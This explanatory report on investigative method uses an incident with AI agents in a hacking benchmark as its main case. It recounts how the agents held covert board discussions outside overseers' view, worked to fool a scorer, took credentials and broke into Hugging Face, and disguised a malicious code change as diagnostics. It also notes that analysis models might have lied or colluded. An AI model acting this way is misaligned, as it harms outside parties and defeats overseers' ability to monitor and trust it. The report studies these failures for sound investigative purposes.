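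OpenAI made a smaller omission of the same kind during its clean-up. According to its technical report, all workloads using the research model's family were reported shut down by 23 July. On 29 July OpenAI shut down another version of the model, which had been little used and was missing from the earlier count. An inventory can look complete when every item on it has been dealt with, even if something was left off.

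Anthropic has since widened its search to 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before, and found no further cases. This makes it much less likely that Anthropic overlooked a whole set of relevant transcripts, but it doesn't show how reliably the search detects incidents in the transcripts it covers. Even if the wider search flagged all four known incidents without help, the confidence interval for its detection rate would be 51 to 100 per cent, so it could still be missing nearly half of such cases.

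Network logs would be a better source B, if Anthropic kept them. A reviewer could sample connections from the test machines to outside addresses, trace each one to its session and check whether the search had included that session. To test whether the search recognizes break-ins, the reviewer could also add transcripts of simulated ones to those being searched and count how many are flagged. The simulations would have to vary, because a search that finds copies of the four known incidents might still miss a fifth that looks different.

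## Testing the leading explanation against its rivals

Investigators can have nearly all the relevant records, count them correctly and still be wrong about why something happened. The *leading explanation* is the account of cause, motive or responsibility that they currently favour. They usually form it early, when they have little evidence, and often keep it longer than they should.

### Why early explanations persist

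Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter demonstrated a simple version of the problem in *Interference in Visual Recognition* (1964). They showed people blurred pictures of common objects and slowly brought them into focus. The blurrier the picture was at the start, or the longer it stayed blurred, the longer people took to recognise the object. Bruner and Potter suggested that people found it hard to let go of their early wrong guesses.

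Investigators have the same difficulty, and their first guess also affects what evidence they collect. A company that blames a stolen password will retrieve its sign-in records, but may let server logs expire that would have pointed to another cause. Much of the evidence investigators do collect will fit several explanations, so an investigator who checks each new item only against the favoured one will keep finding that it fits.

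OpenAI's security staff investigated after agents brought down the company's Artifactory server on 4 July, but OpenAI later had to abandon their early theory of what had happened. In a later post quoted by WIRED, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that the theory at that time was "wildly different from what we know now". WIRED's quotations from the post do not include the theory itself, but Stuckey did write that his team had been unaware of the agents' covert communications.

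The leaders responsible for the response lacked evidence that others at OpenAI already had. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board around 26 May. On 27 June, responders looking into a different alert found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July the company took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were again leaving each other messages in Artifactory.

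### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a long-serving officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency, designed a method for this problem and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He called it analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. His eight steps can be condensed to six:

1. List the rival explanations, including ones that nobody on the team favours. They should exclude one another, since otherwise evidence for one is no evidence against the rest.
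2. List the evidence, and ask everyone who worked on the case to contribute. Include things that ought to be there if an explanation were true but are missing.
3. Draw a table with a row for each item of evidence and a column for each explanation. Take one row at a time and mark how well the item fits every explanation.
4. Look for diagnostic evidence. An item with the same mark in every column can't help anyone choose.
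5. Try to refute each explanation. The best one is the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most in its favour. Then check whether the result depends on one or two items that could be mistaken or forged.
6. Report how likely the rivals still are and what new evidence would change the conclusion. If the leading explanation has lost, record its withdrawal.

Working along the rows is the main difference from what people naturally do, which is to pick their favourite explanation and look down its column for support.

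The agents in the July attack had a small success with step five. Their machines kept resetting, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. Many agents then reported resets while using hardly any memory, and the theory lost support, according to Wijk and colleagues. Later, another agent measured the gap between two large waves of resets and predicted more at the same interval. It persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the predicted wave didn't come. Two waves have only one gap between them, so they could not have contradicted the theory that waves came at regular intervals.

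### Likelihood ratios

The marks in Heuer's table are crude. Two explanations can both "fit" an item of evidence even though one makes it far more likely. A *likelihood ratio* measures the difference. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose somebody has copied a company's customer database. The investigators think an outsider with a stolen password is three times as likely to be responsible as an employee, so the odds are 3 to 1. They then learn that the intruder went straight to the right folder without searching. They judge that 10 per cent of outsiders would do this and 60 per cent of employees. The evidence is six times likelier under the rival explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1/6:

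3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

The odds that an outsider did it are now 1 to 2, so the probability has fallen from 75 per cent to about 33 per cent. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 400 thefts like this one, outsiders would commit 300 and employees 100. Thirty of the outsiders and 60 of the employees would go straight to the folder, so employees would commit twice as many of the thefts with that feature.

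A table of ticks and crosses could have hidden this. A reviewer could fairly have marked the evidence as consistent with both explanations, because an outsider might well have known where to look.

The odds will be wrong if the percentages are wrong, and the percentages are usually guesses. The odds will also be wrong if the investigators count the same evidence twice. For example, they might also notice that the intruder took only two minutes. The visit was short because the intruder didn't have to search, so this observation adds almost nothing to the first. Multiplying by another 1/6 would wrongly bring the odds to 1 to 12.

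The evidence connecting OpenAI's agents with the Hugging Face break-in varied in strength. The rival explanation was that the two companies were dealing with separate attacks. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's realisation of the connection to when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. This match was a good reason for suspicion, but it wouldn't have been very surprising even with two attacks, because some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed in public, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them. The address of OpenAI's Artifactory server was much stronger evidence of a connection, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to leave a trace of it at Hugging Face.

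### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Investigators still disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but part of the reason is that the agents held a false belief about scoring. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of text that proves it has broken into the target program. Within hours of setting up their main message board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without using the specified vulnerability.

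Wijk and colleagues understood from OpenAI that it ran no such check. The agents could have passed by handing in the flags, but hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. They were unlikely to discover the mistake because each run ended when the agent submitted its answer.

Hugging Face said the models were searching its datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym, Fortune reported in July. OpenAI's technical report gave a similar explanation a month later, but Wijk and colleagues thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

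None of them published the kind of table Heuer recommended, but their evidence is enough to fill one in. The third explanation is that the agents were seeking more access and credentials in general, whatever their eventual use.

| Evidence | Wanted solutions | Wanted to understand the scorer | Wanted wider access | Separates the first two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents copied private files from CyberGym, a similar benchmark | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly | No |
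| Agents collected credentials and spread through Hugging Face's clusters | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Agents could already produce the flag for any task | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits | Partly |
| Many agents were confident that their task was impossible | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits | Yes |
| Most work on the board just before the attack was about fooling the scorer | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly | Yes |
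| Of 100 agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials | Fits | Fits | Fits | Barely |
| An AI classifier judged the scorer to be the main motive of about 60 of the 100, and solutions or transcripts that of about 30 | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly | Yes |

Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its systems, which is the evidence in the first two rows. A benchmark archive might contain solutions, scoring code or both, so an agent looking for either would have copied the same files. Hugging Face's explanation was reasonable, but its evidence fitted METR's explanation just as well. All the evidence that distinguishes the two explanations comes from the agents' reasoning and messages, which METR and Redwood had.

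The belief that tasks were impossible is probably the strongest piece of evidence. An agent that thinks no solution exists has little reason to steal one. WIRED reported that OpenAI counted more than a hundred impossible tasks in ExploitGym. Agents that cheated usually had one of these tasks, but some did not, so this reasoning doesn't apply to every agent.

The flags are weaker evidence than they seem. Even after it had the flag, the agent might have wanted an answer key so that it could copy a worked attack that used the right vulnerability, because it believed the scorer would also check its method.

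The figures of 97 and 89 barely separate the two explanations, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have shown both interests. The explanations therefore conflict only over which motive was the main one, and the answer depends heavily on the last row.

The classifications in that row may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues had no time to inspect them closely, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent looking for other agents' transcripts might have wanted a solution or might have wanted to see how the scorer had treated them. If 15 of the 60 agents classified as interested in the scorer actually wanted a solution, the two motives would be tied at 45 each. The classifier was also GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team found often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

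The 100 agents were the ones that joined between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July, the busiest hour for joining, so they weren't a random sample of the 700 attackers either. Agents that had started the search for Hugging Face credentials two days earlier may have had other reasons. Many of the 100 had probably read the same messages on the board urging them to join, so their stated reasons may partly repeat those messages.

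Some agents had a motive that isn't in the table. PHASEONE[big], the agent that coordinated much of the cheating research, hoped that Hugging Face's infrastructure might also supply the programs that ExploitGym agents had to attack. If so, the agents could have swapped in easier versions they had already built. The classifier found an interest in resetting the targets in 25 of the 100 transcripts. JAN183411, the agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, wanted to read the logs of earlier agents that had worked on its exact task. It thought the logs might contain new ideas even if every attempt had failed.

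The agents' reasoning, their messages and the projects they worked on before the attack are good evidence that they wanted information about the scorer. It is more likely than not that most of them wanted this information more than they wanted solutions, but a careful human reading of a few dozen transcripts could overturn that conclusion. Hugging Face's explanation was more incomplete than wrong, since nearly nine in ten of these agents showed an interest in solutions or transcripts.

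The best further evidence would be what the agents did with the files. If agents searched an archive for scoring code, that would support METR's view, and if they looked up their own task and tried the attack they found there, that would support Hugging Face's. The investigators didn't look closely at which cheating methods agents ended up using. One obstacle was that many of the most important agents had stopped suddenly before they could submit anything.

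### Why so many agents stopped on 12 July

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same time. By early that morning, all eleven agents the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. One explanation is that the agents had used up their budgets, the limits on how much work each could do. The other is that something outside the agents stopped them.

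Wijk and colleagues favoured an outside stop over exhausted budgets. Budgets varied, so agents that ran out should have finished at different times. The agents that stopped included much of two batches that started at different times. Agents also discussed their remaining budgets on the board, but the investigators had not seen them mention a time when many would run out together. All of this would be expected from an outside stop but surprising if the budgets had simply run out.

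A third possibility is that the agents kept working and only the recording stopped. In its completeness test, METR had found a few messages that agents sent after their transcripts ended, so this did happen sometimes. But activity on the board also fell sharply, which would not have happened if most of the agents had still been posting.

An outside stop is therefore the best of the three explanations, but it could mean that a machine failed, a time limit expired or a person ended the run. The investigators didn't examine the last steps of these transcripts. An agent near the end of its budget would probably have been submitting an answer or handing over its notes, while one cut off from outside might have stopped halfway through a command. OpenAI's records of when it started and stopped jobs could settle the matter. The cause affects how to interpret the end of the attack, because the group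 that Hugging Face locked out on 13 July had already lost its leaders, possibly by accident.

### Seven agents in five minutes

On the evening of 9 July, several agents were testing a way to fake command output by forcing too much text into a reply. An agent called ARVO66040 noticed that the volunteers had all gone quiet and warned the others to stop. Wijk and colleagues checked when agents' runs had ended and found that seven had stopped in the five minutes before the warning. No other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four.

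Chance is a poor explanation for this. If agents had been stopping independently at an average of one per interval, which would fit a usual maximum of about four, the probability of seven or more stopping in any particular interval would be about 1 in 12,000. Sixteen hours contain 192 such intervals, so the probability of this happening in at least one of them would be under 2 per cent.

Ruling out chance doesn't show that the experiment caused the stops. ARVO66040 posted its warning because agents had gone quiet, so the warning would have followed a cluster of stops whatever had caused them. If a machine fault had killed seven agents at once, the timing would have been the same. The investigators also noted later periods in which many more agents stopped together, so the experiment can't be the only cause of such clusters.

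A reviewer could distinguish between the two explanations by checking whether the seven were the volunteers and whether each had just run the experiment. The investigators had no chance to check this. The experiment is still probably the cause, because the volunteers were interfering with the system that ran their commands, and another agent's run had ended about 22 seconds after it tried something similar.

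### Trials of Heuer's method

Intelligence agencies taught analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for years before many people had tested it. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Paul Lehner and colleagues gave 24 people a file of evidence about a real explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Participants tended to give more weight to evidence that supported the explanation they already believed. ACH reduced this tendency, but only among those with no professional experience in analysis.

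David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested 50 intelligence analysts for *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to. They knew each tribe's size and how common various characteristics were within it, so their answers could be compared with a correct probability. One group used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which it had just been trained, while the other worked however it liked. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's final answers were slightly more accurate.

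In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel studied how analysts work through such a problem by randomly assigning 50 of them to use ACH or not. Those using ACH skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and there were signs that it could make judgements less consistent and less accurate. This paper and the previous one share two authors and may describe the same analysts, so together they are weaker evidence than two unrelated trials would be.

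People haven't done much better with likelihood ratios. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a step-by-step version of the odds calculation. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them handle overlapping evidence. The formula is correct, but people still have to supply sensible numbers and notice when two pieces of evidence are really one.

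Defenders of ACH reply that the trials measure the wrong thing. Heuer claimed that the method ensures a sound process but did not promise correct answers, and he warned analysts not to let the table dictate their conclusion. ACH also leaves a record that a colleague can inspect row by row. The participants had little practice and worked alone. Their puzzles often came with a complete list of explanations, whereas in a real investigation, thinking of the right one can be the hardest part.

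Much of this is fair. Nobody at Hugging Face could have put PHASEONE[big]'s hopes for the test targets in a table without first thinking of them, and a trial that supplies all the explanations can't show whether ACH helps people think of them. But that benefit is still unproven, because the trials didn't measure it. Heuer also meant the method to counter people's attachment to their first explanation, and the results on that point are weak. A reviewer has better reason to use the table to show their reasoning than to trust an answer because it came from a table.

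### What improved accuracy

In the 2018 trial, simple corrections to the analysts' answers did far more for accuracy than ACH. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes often did not add up to 100 per cent. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they did, then averaged them across analysts. Together these steps cut the average error by 61 per cent. The 2020 study also found large gains from both steps.

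The simplest way to make the first correction is to divide each probability by the total. If a reviewer gives four explanations 50, 40, 30 and 20 per cent, the total is 140, and the corrected figures are about 36, 29, 21 and 14 per cent. Averaging different people's estimates helps because their different mistakes partly cancel out. It can't correct a mistake they all share, such as one caused by the same missing logs.

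Some kinds of training have worked too. Mandel reported in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (2015) that 43 analysts gave more consistent probabilities after a short lesson in laying out the information in a problem. He compared the same people before and after, without a control group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), by Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, provides stronger evidence from training experiments over four years of forecasting tournaments. Less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent compared with a control group. Forecasting world events is a different job from explaining an intrusion, so the gain might not fully carry over.

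METR's question about motive would suit this approach. Five reviewers could each read the same 30 transcripts and, before seeing anyone else's answers, write down how likely each motive was to be the main one. Someone would then rescale and average the figures and publish the spread alongside the average. If the reviewers disagreed widely, the agents' reasoning may be too ambiguous to support a ranking of their motives.

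## Using an AI model as the second reviewer

Few organisations have enough people to check thousands of vulnerability reports. In January 2026 the curl project closed its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting flaws, after AI-generated submissions had pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 per cent. Two months later HackerOne paused a similar programme because reviewers could not keep up with the volume. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) cites both cases as background to a method in which AI models test AI-generated findings before a maintainer sees them.

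An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. How likely this is depends largely on what the reviewer can see and whether it has to prove its claims.

### Five ways to set up the review

| Arrangement | What the reviewer receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked again | The whole conversation, including its first answer | The same answer or a revised one |
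| Fresh instance | The claim and the raw evidence, without the reasoning behind the claim | A verdict, with the log lines or code that support it |
| Different model | The same material as a fresh instance, but the model comes from another developer | A verdict, with the supporting evidence |
| Refuter | The claim, the evidence and an instruction to disprove the claim | A specific objection, or a statement that it found none |
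| Test writer | The claim, the software and a machine to run it on | A program, its output and the result of a control |

Asking the same model again takes the least effort but is usually the weakest form of second review. Drata's *Phantom Findings* (2026) describes an internal AI tool that a user asked six times whether a set of fixes had reached a particular branch of code. The tool listed three fixes as unresolved, then reversed itself and said that all of them were in place. At least one answer must have been wrong, and the user couldn't tell which by repeating the question. Drata still recommends asking a model to list the assumptions in its answer that the data doesn't support. That is more useful than asking whether it is sure, because a person can check each assumption.

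A fresh instance has not already given an answer that could bias its review. Agarwal cites an experiment by T.-E. Song in which reviews in a new session were better than reviews in the session that had produced the work. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1 per cent of the time. Song also found that extra rounds of review made the results worse.

At one stage Agarwal used three refuters and gave one a full summary of the case, one a selective summary and one only the claim. He put more weight on a reviewer that reached a different conclusion without the summary than on agreement among reviewers that had all read it.

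A model told to refute a claim can nearly always produce some objection. Agarwal therefore required refuters to base their objections on the code, and had other agents argue at the same time that the flaw was exploitable.

A reviewer that writes a test has to produce something other people can run, so its opinion matters less. But the test can be wrong too. One of Agarwal's agents wrote a program to show that the cryptographic library wolfSSL leaked a secret value, but the program detected a value it had calculated itself. Running the test on a version without the suspected flaw, as a control, should expose this kind of mistake.

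### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share p of the errors in a report, and their misses have correlation r. The share that both miss is:

both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is what two unrelated reviewers would both miss, and the second is the extra overlap. If r is 0, knowing what one reviewer missed doesn't help predict what the other missed, and if r is 1, they miss exactly the same errors.

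With p = 0.1 and r = 0, 1 per cent of errors get past both reviewers. With r = 0.5, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent. The second reviewer then catches fewer than half of the errors that the first missed.

A weaker second reviewer can be the better choice if its misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors and the second misses 30 per cent, the two together miss 3 per cent (0.1 × 0.3).

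Measurements on other kinds of question suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched about 13 and 33 per cent of the time.

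Using models from different companies has limited benefit. Sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers. The two best models available may therefore fail on the same cases.

These percentages measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong, so they aren't values of r. A security review often ends in yes or no, and in that case two reviewers that are both wrong always agree.

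*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) directly measured the correlation between models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. Pairwise correlations between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. With r = 0.77 in the formula above, both reviewers would miss the same 7.9 per cent of errors, so the second would add very little.

That is probably too pessimistic for security reviews. When an event surprises everybody, all the forecasts are wrong in the same direction, however similar the models are. The paper compares its result with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That range comes from earlier research on other forecasts, so the gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks.

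Adding more reviewers and taking a vote doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the group had nearly all the answers and only needed a better way to combine them. The dissenting votes are still worth keeping, because a human reviewer can start with the findings on which the models disagreed.

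### Favouring its own work and giving in to objections

A model may also judge its own work too favourably. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises earlier research in which leading models could recognise their own text and preferred it to that of other models. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. Removing the author's name from a finding may therefore not hide who wrote it.

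The size of this bias is hard to measure, because a model that writes better answers than its rivals ought to prefer its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for confusing this justified preference with bias. The better tests use problems with known answers, such as mathematics, so that researchers can tell the two apart.

Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers to mark other models. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. Judges also underrated more accurate models, since they couldn't give credit for correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. Some judges were especially generous to models from their own company. Having a small model check a stronger one may save money, but the small model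 may reject correct findings that are beyond its ability.

Models can change a correct answer just because someone objects. Researchers often test this with a sequence of increasingly strong rebuttals. *FIGS* (2026) describes one such test, SycEval, which uses questions about mathematics and medicine. The first rebuttal contradicts the model's answer, and later ones add a claim of expertise, then a justification and finally an invented citation. SycEval's overall rate of giving in counts every change between a right and a wrong answer, including useful corrections. A reviewer should look at the two directions separately, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does. It calls a change from right to wrong regressive and a change from wrong to right progressive.

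Asking a model "are you sure?" is a poor test of its answers, because objections without evidence seem to do more harm than good. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such objections made models abandon correct answers, and that neither objections nor repeated questions corrected wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose a model has classified 80 out of 100 findings correctly and a reviewer challenges every answer. If the model abandons 10 per cent of its correct answers and fixes none of the wrong ones, it ends up with 72 correct.

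*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were more likely to accept a challenge if it included reasoning, even when the reasoning was wrong. The study also distinguishes between a model responding to a user's objection during a conversation, where it often defers, and a model judging competing answers. A team with two conflicting accounts of a log could therefore give both to a fresh model instance, in random order and without saying which came first.

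AI judges also tend to accept whatever they are reviewing. Agarwal cites research by Jain and colleagues in which judges accepted 96 per cent of valid outputs but rejected fewer than 25 per cent of invalid ones. If 40 of 50 reported flaws were real, a judge with these rates would pass about 38 real flaws and at least 7 or 8 false ones, raising precision from 80 per cent to no more than 84. Jain and colleagues got better results by letting a minority of judges veto an output than by combining the verdicts of 14 models. A veto makes false findings less likely to pass but also makes true ones easier to reject.

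### Filtering scanner warnings

Traditional security scanners warn about any code that resembles a flaw, so they produce many false alarms. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested whether AI agents could filter them out. The study combined three models with three agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model open files and run commands.

Xiong and Zhang's largest test used small Java programs, 1,415 with a deliberate flaw and 1,325 without. At least one of four scanners raised an alarm on 1,303 of the safe programs, or 98.3 per cent. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 in a framework called SWE-agent, reduced that share to 6.3 per cent. But it also dismissed the flaw in 314 of the 1,411 flawed programs it finished, or 22 per cent.

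The error rate depended heavily on the kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Share of real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's code in a visitor's browser) | 0.4% |
| SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query) | 1.1% |
| Command injection (slipping commands into the operating system) | 2.4% |
| Cookies that browsers may send without encryption | 50.0% |
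| Mixing trusted and untrusted data | 77.1% |
| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

The last four kinds account for about 289 of the 314 mistakes. The agent was good at following an attacker's input through a program, but it often dismissed weak encryption as bad practice rather than a vulnerability. Some of these dismissals reflect a disagreement about what counts as a flaw, like the one between Mythos Preview and curl's security team, but they are still a problem for a company that ran the scanner to find weak encryption.

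Checking only the warnings the filter kept would not have revealed how many real flaws it removed. If it kept 1,097 real flaws and about 83 false alarms, their precision would be 93 per cent, even though the filter had removed more than a fifth of the real flaws.

Xiong and Zhang also sampled 50 warnings from real Java projects. Two matched known fixes, and one of the researchers labelled the other 48 by hand. The combinations struck very different balances. These counts are reconstructed from the published percentages, and the totals vary because some runs didn't finish:

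| Model, all in the OpenHands framework | False alarms removed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |

According to the paper's abstract, the combinations identified at most 93.3 per cent of the false alarms on these projects. GPT-5 reached that figure but also dismissed two thirds of the real flaws.

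Results were much better on 50 warnings from C and C++ projects. The developers had fixed the code after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised the fixes. Running in SWE-agent, the model removed 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only 1 of 28 real problems. It removed only 8 false alarms when it had to answer in one step. Giving it all the files the agent had opened didn't raise that number, so the advantage seems to come from reading something and then deciding what to look at next.

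This test was easier in one respect, because at least 12 of the 22 false alarms were claims that a variable was unused, which an agent can refute by finding where the program uses it. All three models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better on the harder kinds of flaw. Based on their evidence, Xiong and Zhang advised against letting agents suppress warnings automatically.

Giving a model more freedom can make it less accurate. In one study, DeepSeek Chat misclassified 145 safe programs when run as an agent in SWE-agent, though it had classified them correctly in one step. It often looked for other problems, such as error messages that reveal too much, instead of checking the one in the warning. Asking a narrow question, with a separate place to report anything else, might prevent this.

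### When every reviewer agreed and was wrong

Agarwal combined several of these arrangements in a 31-day search for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. AI reviewers rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidate vulnerabilities. The project led to four CVEs, and outside maintainers or standards bodies accepted several other findings.

The worst mistake came from an early search of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten reviewers, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, all confirmed a flaw that didn't exist. They thought an attacker could send altered messages and learn from OpenSSL's responses whether each had decrypted into a valid form, which can gradually reveal a secret. A fresh instance then compiled the software, ran three tests and found that the supposedly different responses were identical.

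All ten had assumed that a valid form meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key. For an altered message, OpenSSL recovers a wrong key and fails a later check, so an attacker sees the same response either way. If each reviewer had independently had an even chance of making this mistake, the chance of all ten making it would have been about 1 in 1,000, so a shared blind spot is a much better explanation. Agarwal sometimes says more than 80 agents were wrong, but according to his detailed account, the whole search used 80 agents, and ten agents were assigned to confirm the flaw.

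The reviewers also unanimously rejected a real flaw, later catalogued as CVE-2026-41254. They accepted that lcms2, a colour management library, could miscalculate the size of a table, but thought an attacker would need to deliver a file of at least 174 megabytes, and recommended not reporting it. Agarwal overruled them after another agent, assigned to search for workable table dimensions, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered the flaw.

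In both cases the reviewers relied on reasoning when they could have run a test. Agarwal now requires a practical test before he reports a security flaw, but the lcms2 case shows that rejections need one too. Proving that no small file can trigger a flaw is much harder than proving that one particular file does.

Reviews by a different model were also useful. In a search of the file-system library libfuse, OpenAI's Codex found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that Claude models had approved. The Wilson interval for that rate is about 6 to 38 per cent, so the result is better evidence that such errors exist than of how common they are.

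The published figures make it hard to tell how much each stage contributed. Agarwal estimated that the first stage rejected 63 per cent of the candidates and the next rejected 42 per cent of the rest. That would leave about 37 of the 171, close to the 36 that survived the whole process, yet he credits the last stage, which used a different model, with about five more rejections. The discrepancy may arise partly because some searches added new candidates partway through. He assigned rejections to stages afterwards, without a second person to check, and never removed a stage to see what would change.

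Nobody measured how many of the 135 rejected candidates were real. The project had one experienced operator, who reinstated one of them. The project is good evidence that AI reviewers can unanimously accept a false finding or reject a real one, but it can't show how often this happens.

An AI reviewer can wrongly reject a finding for simple reasons. In Sunglasses' *The Audit That Almost Deleted a Real CVE* (2026), an AI auditor rejected a cited security advisory as nonexistent because the capital letters in its reference number looked suspicious. The agent that had written the citation then opened the advisory's web page and confirmed that it existed. This is one company's account of its own system, but Agarwal saw something similar when models refused tasks because they wrongly judged real CVE numbers to be nonexistent. Sunglasses now requires its auditors to look up a reference and attach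 the result before they reject it as invented.

### METR's analysis agents

A test program can't determine what an AI agent meant by something it wrote. METR and Redwood's analysis agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, had to answer many such questions. Some of their errors were factual, such as the incomplete draft figure and the invented dataset differences. The team could at least check these errors against the original files, though it took some time to notice the missing data.

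Errors of judgement were harder to deal with. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the first agent's actions were malicious and deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues considered its account substantially misleading.

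They then had another analysis agent review the behaviour. It replied that the first write-up might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. It added that, as far as the attacking agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

So the second opinion made the account less accurate. Both analysis agents used the same model, which the team had noticed often adopted the perspective of the agent in the transcript. A reviewer that received only the change, its label and the origin of the credentials would have had fewer excuses to repeat. Better still, the reviewer could have used a model from another developer. The team used a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort messages by project, but that was also OpenAI's.

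Wijk and colleagues worried that the anecdotes in their report might make the agents look more honest, more impressive and better coordinated than they were. Overstating the agents' honesty would make the incident seem less alarming, but overstating the other two qualities would make it seem more alarming, so readers can't correct for both biases by adjusting the whole report in one direction.

The investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. During the attack, the model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted. The investigators thought reading about this might make the analysis agents more likely to collude too. They noticed no specific lies but weren't confident they would have caught one. A second instance of the same model would have been a weak check on whether the first had lied.

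Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" in a post on X. He wrote that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, incomplete or very hard to understand. Each agent could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, and the agents seemed to struggle to get useful analysis from their sub-agents.

The team checked the most important claims by hand where it could, and asked the agents to set out their arguments with evidence so that a person could follow them. It also merged two categories on its graphs because the classifier had trouble distinguishing attempts to fool the scorer from attempts to alter transcripts.

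Still, Wijk and colleagues thought that without AI, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Greenblatt agreed that the team had established the overall story and had a fairly good picture of the agents' reasoning on several important topics. But he thought incidents were becoming harder to understand faster than AI was improving at helping people understand them. His concern is reasonable, because the agents doing the analysis were about as capable as those they were studying and still struggled to explain them, although one investigation can't establish such a trend.

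### Which tasks to delegate

The evidence best supports delegating tasks whose results a person can check quickly, such as searching for records. METR's analysis agent traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact actions that had sent them, and anyone with the transcripts could open those actions to check the matches.

AI models are also useful for writing and running tests. A person still has to check that the test measures the software's behaviour, but reading a short program and running a control takes much less time than finding the flaw. AI refuters are useful for challenging severity ratings too. In Agarwal's project they lowered the score in 8 of 9 cases. Nobody tested whether all the lower scores were right, so it is better to treat them as objections for a person to consider than as corrections.

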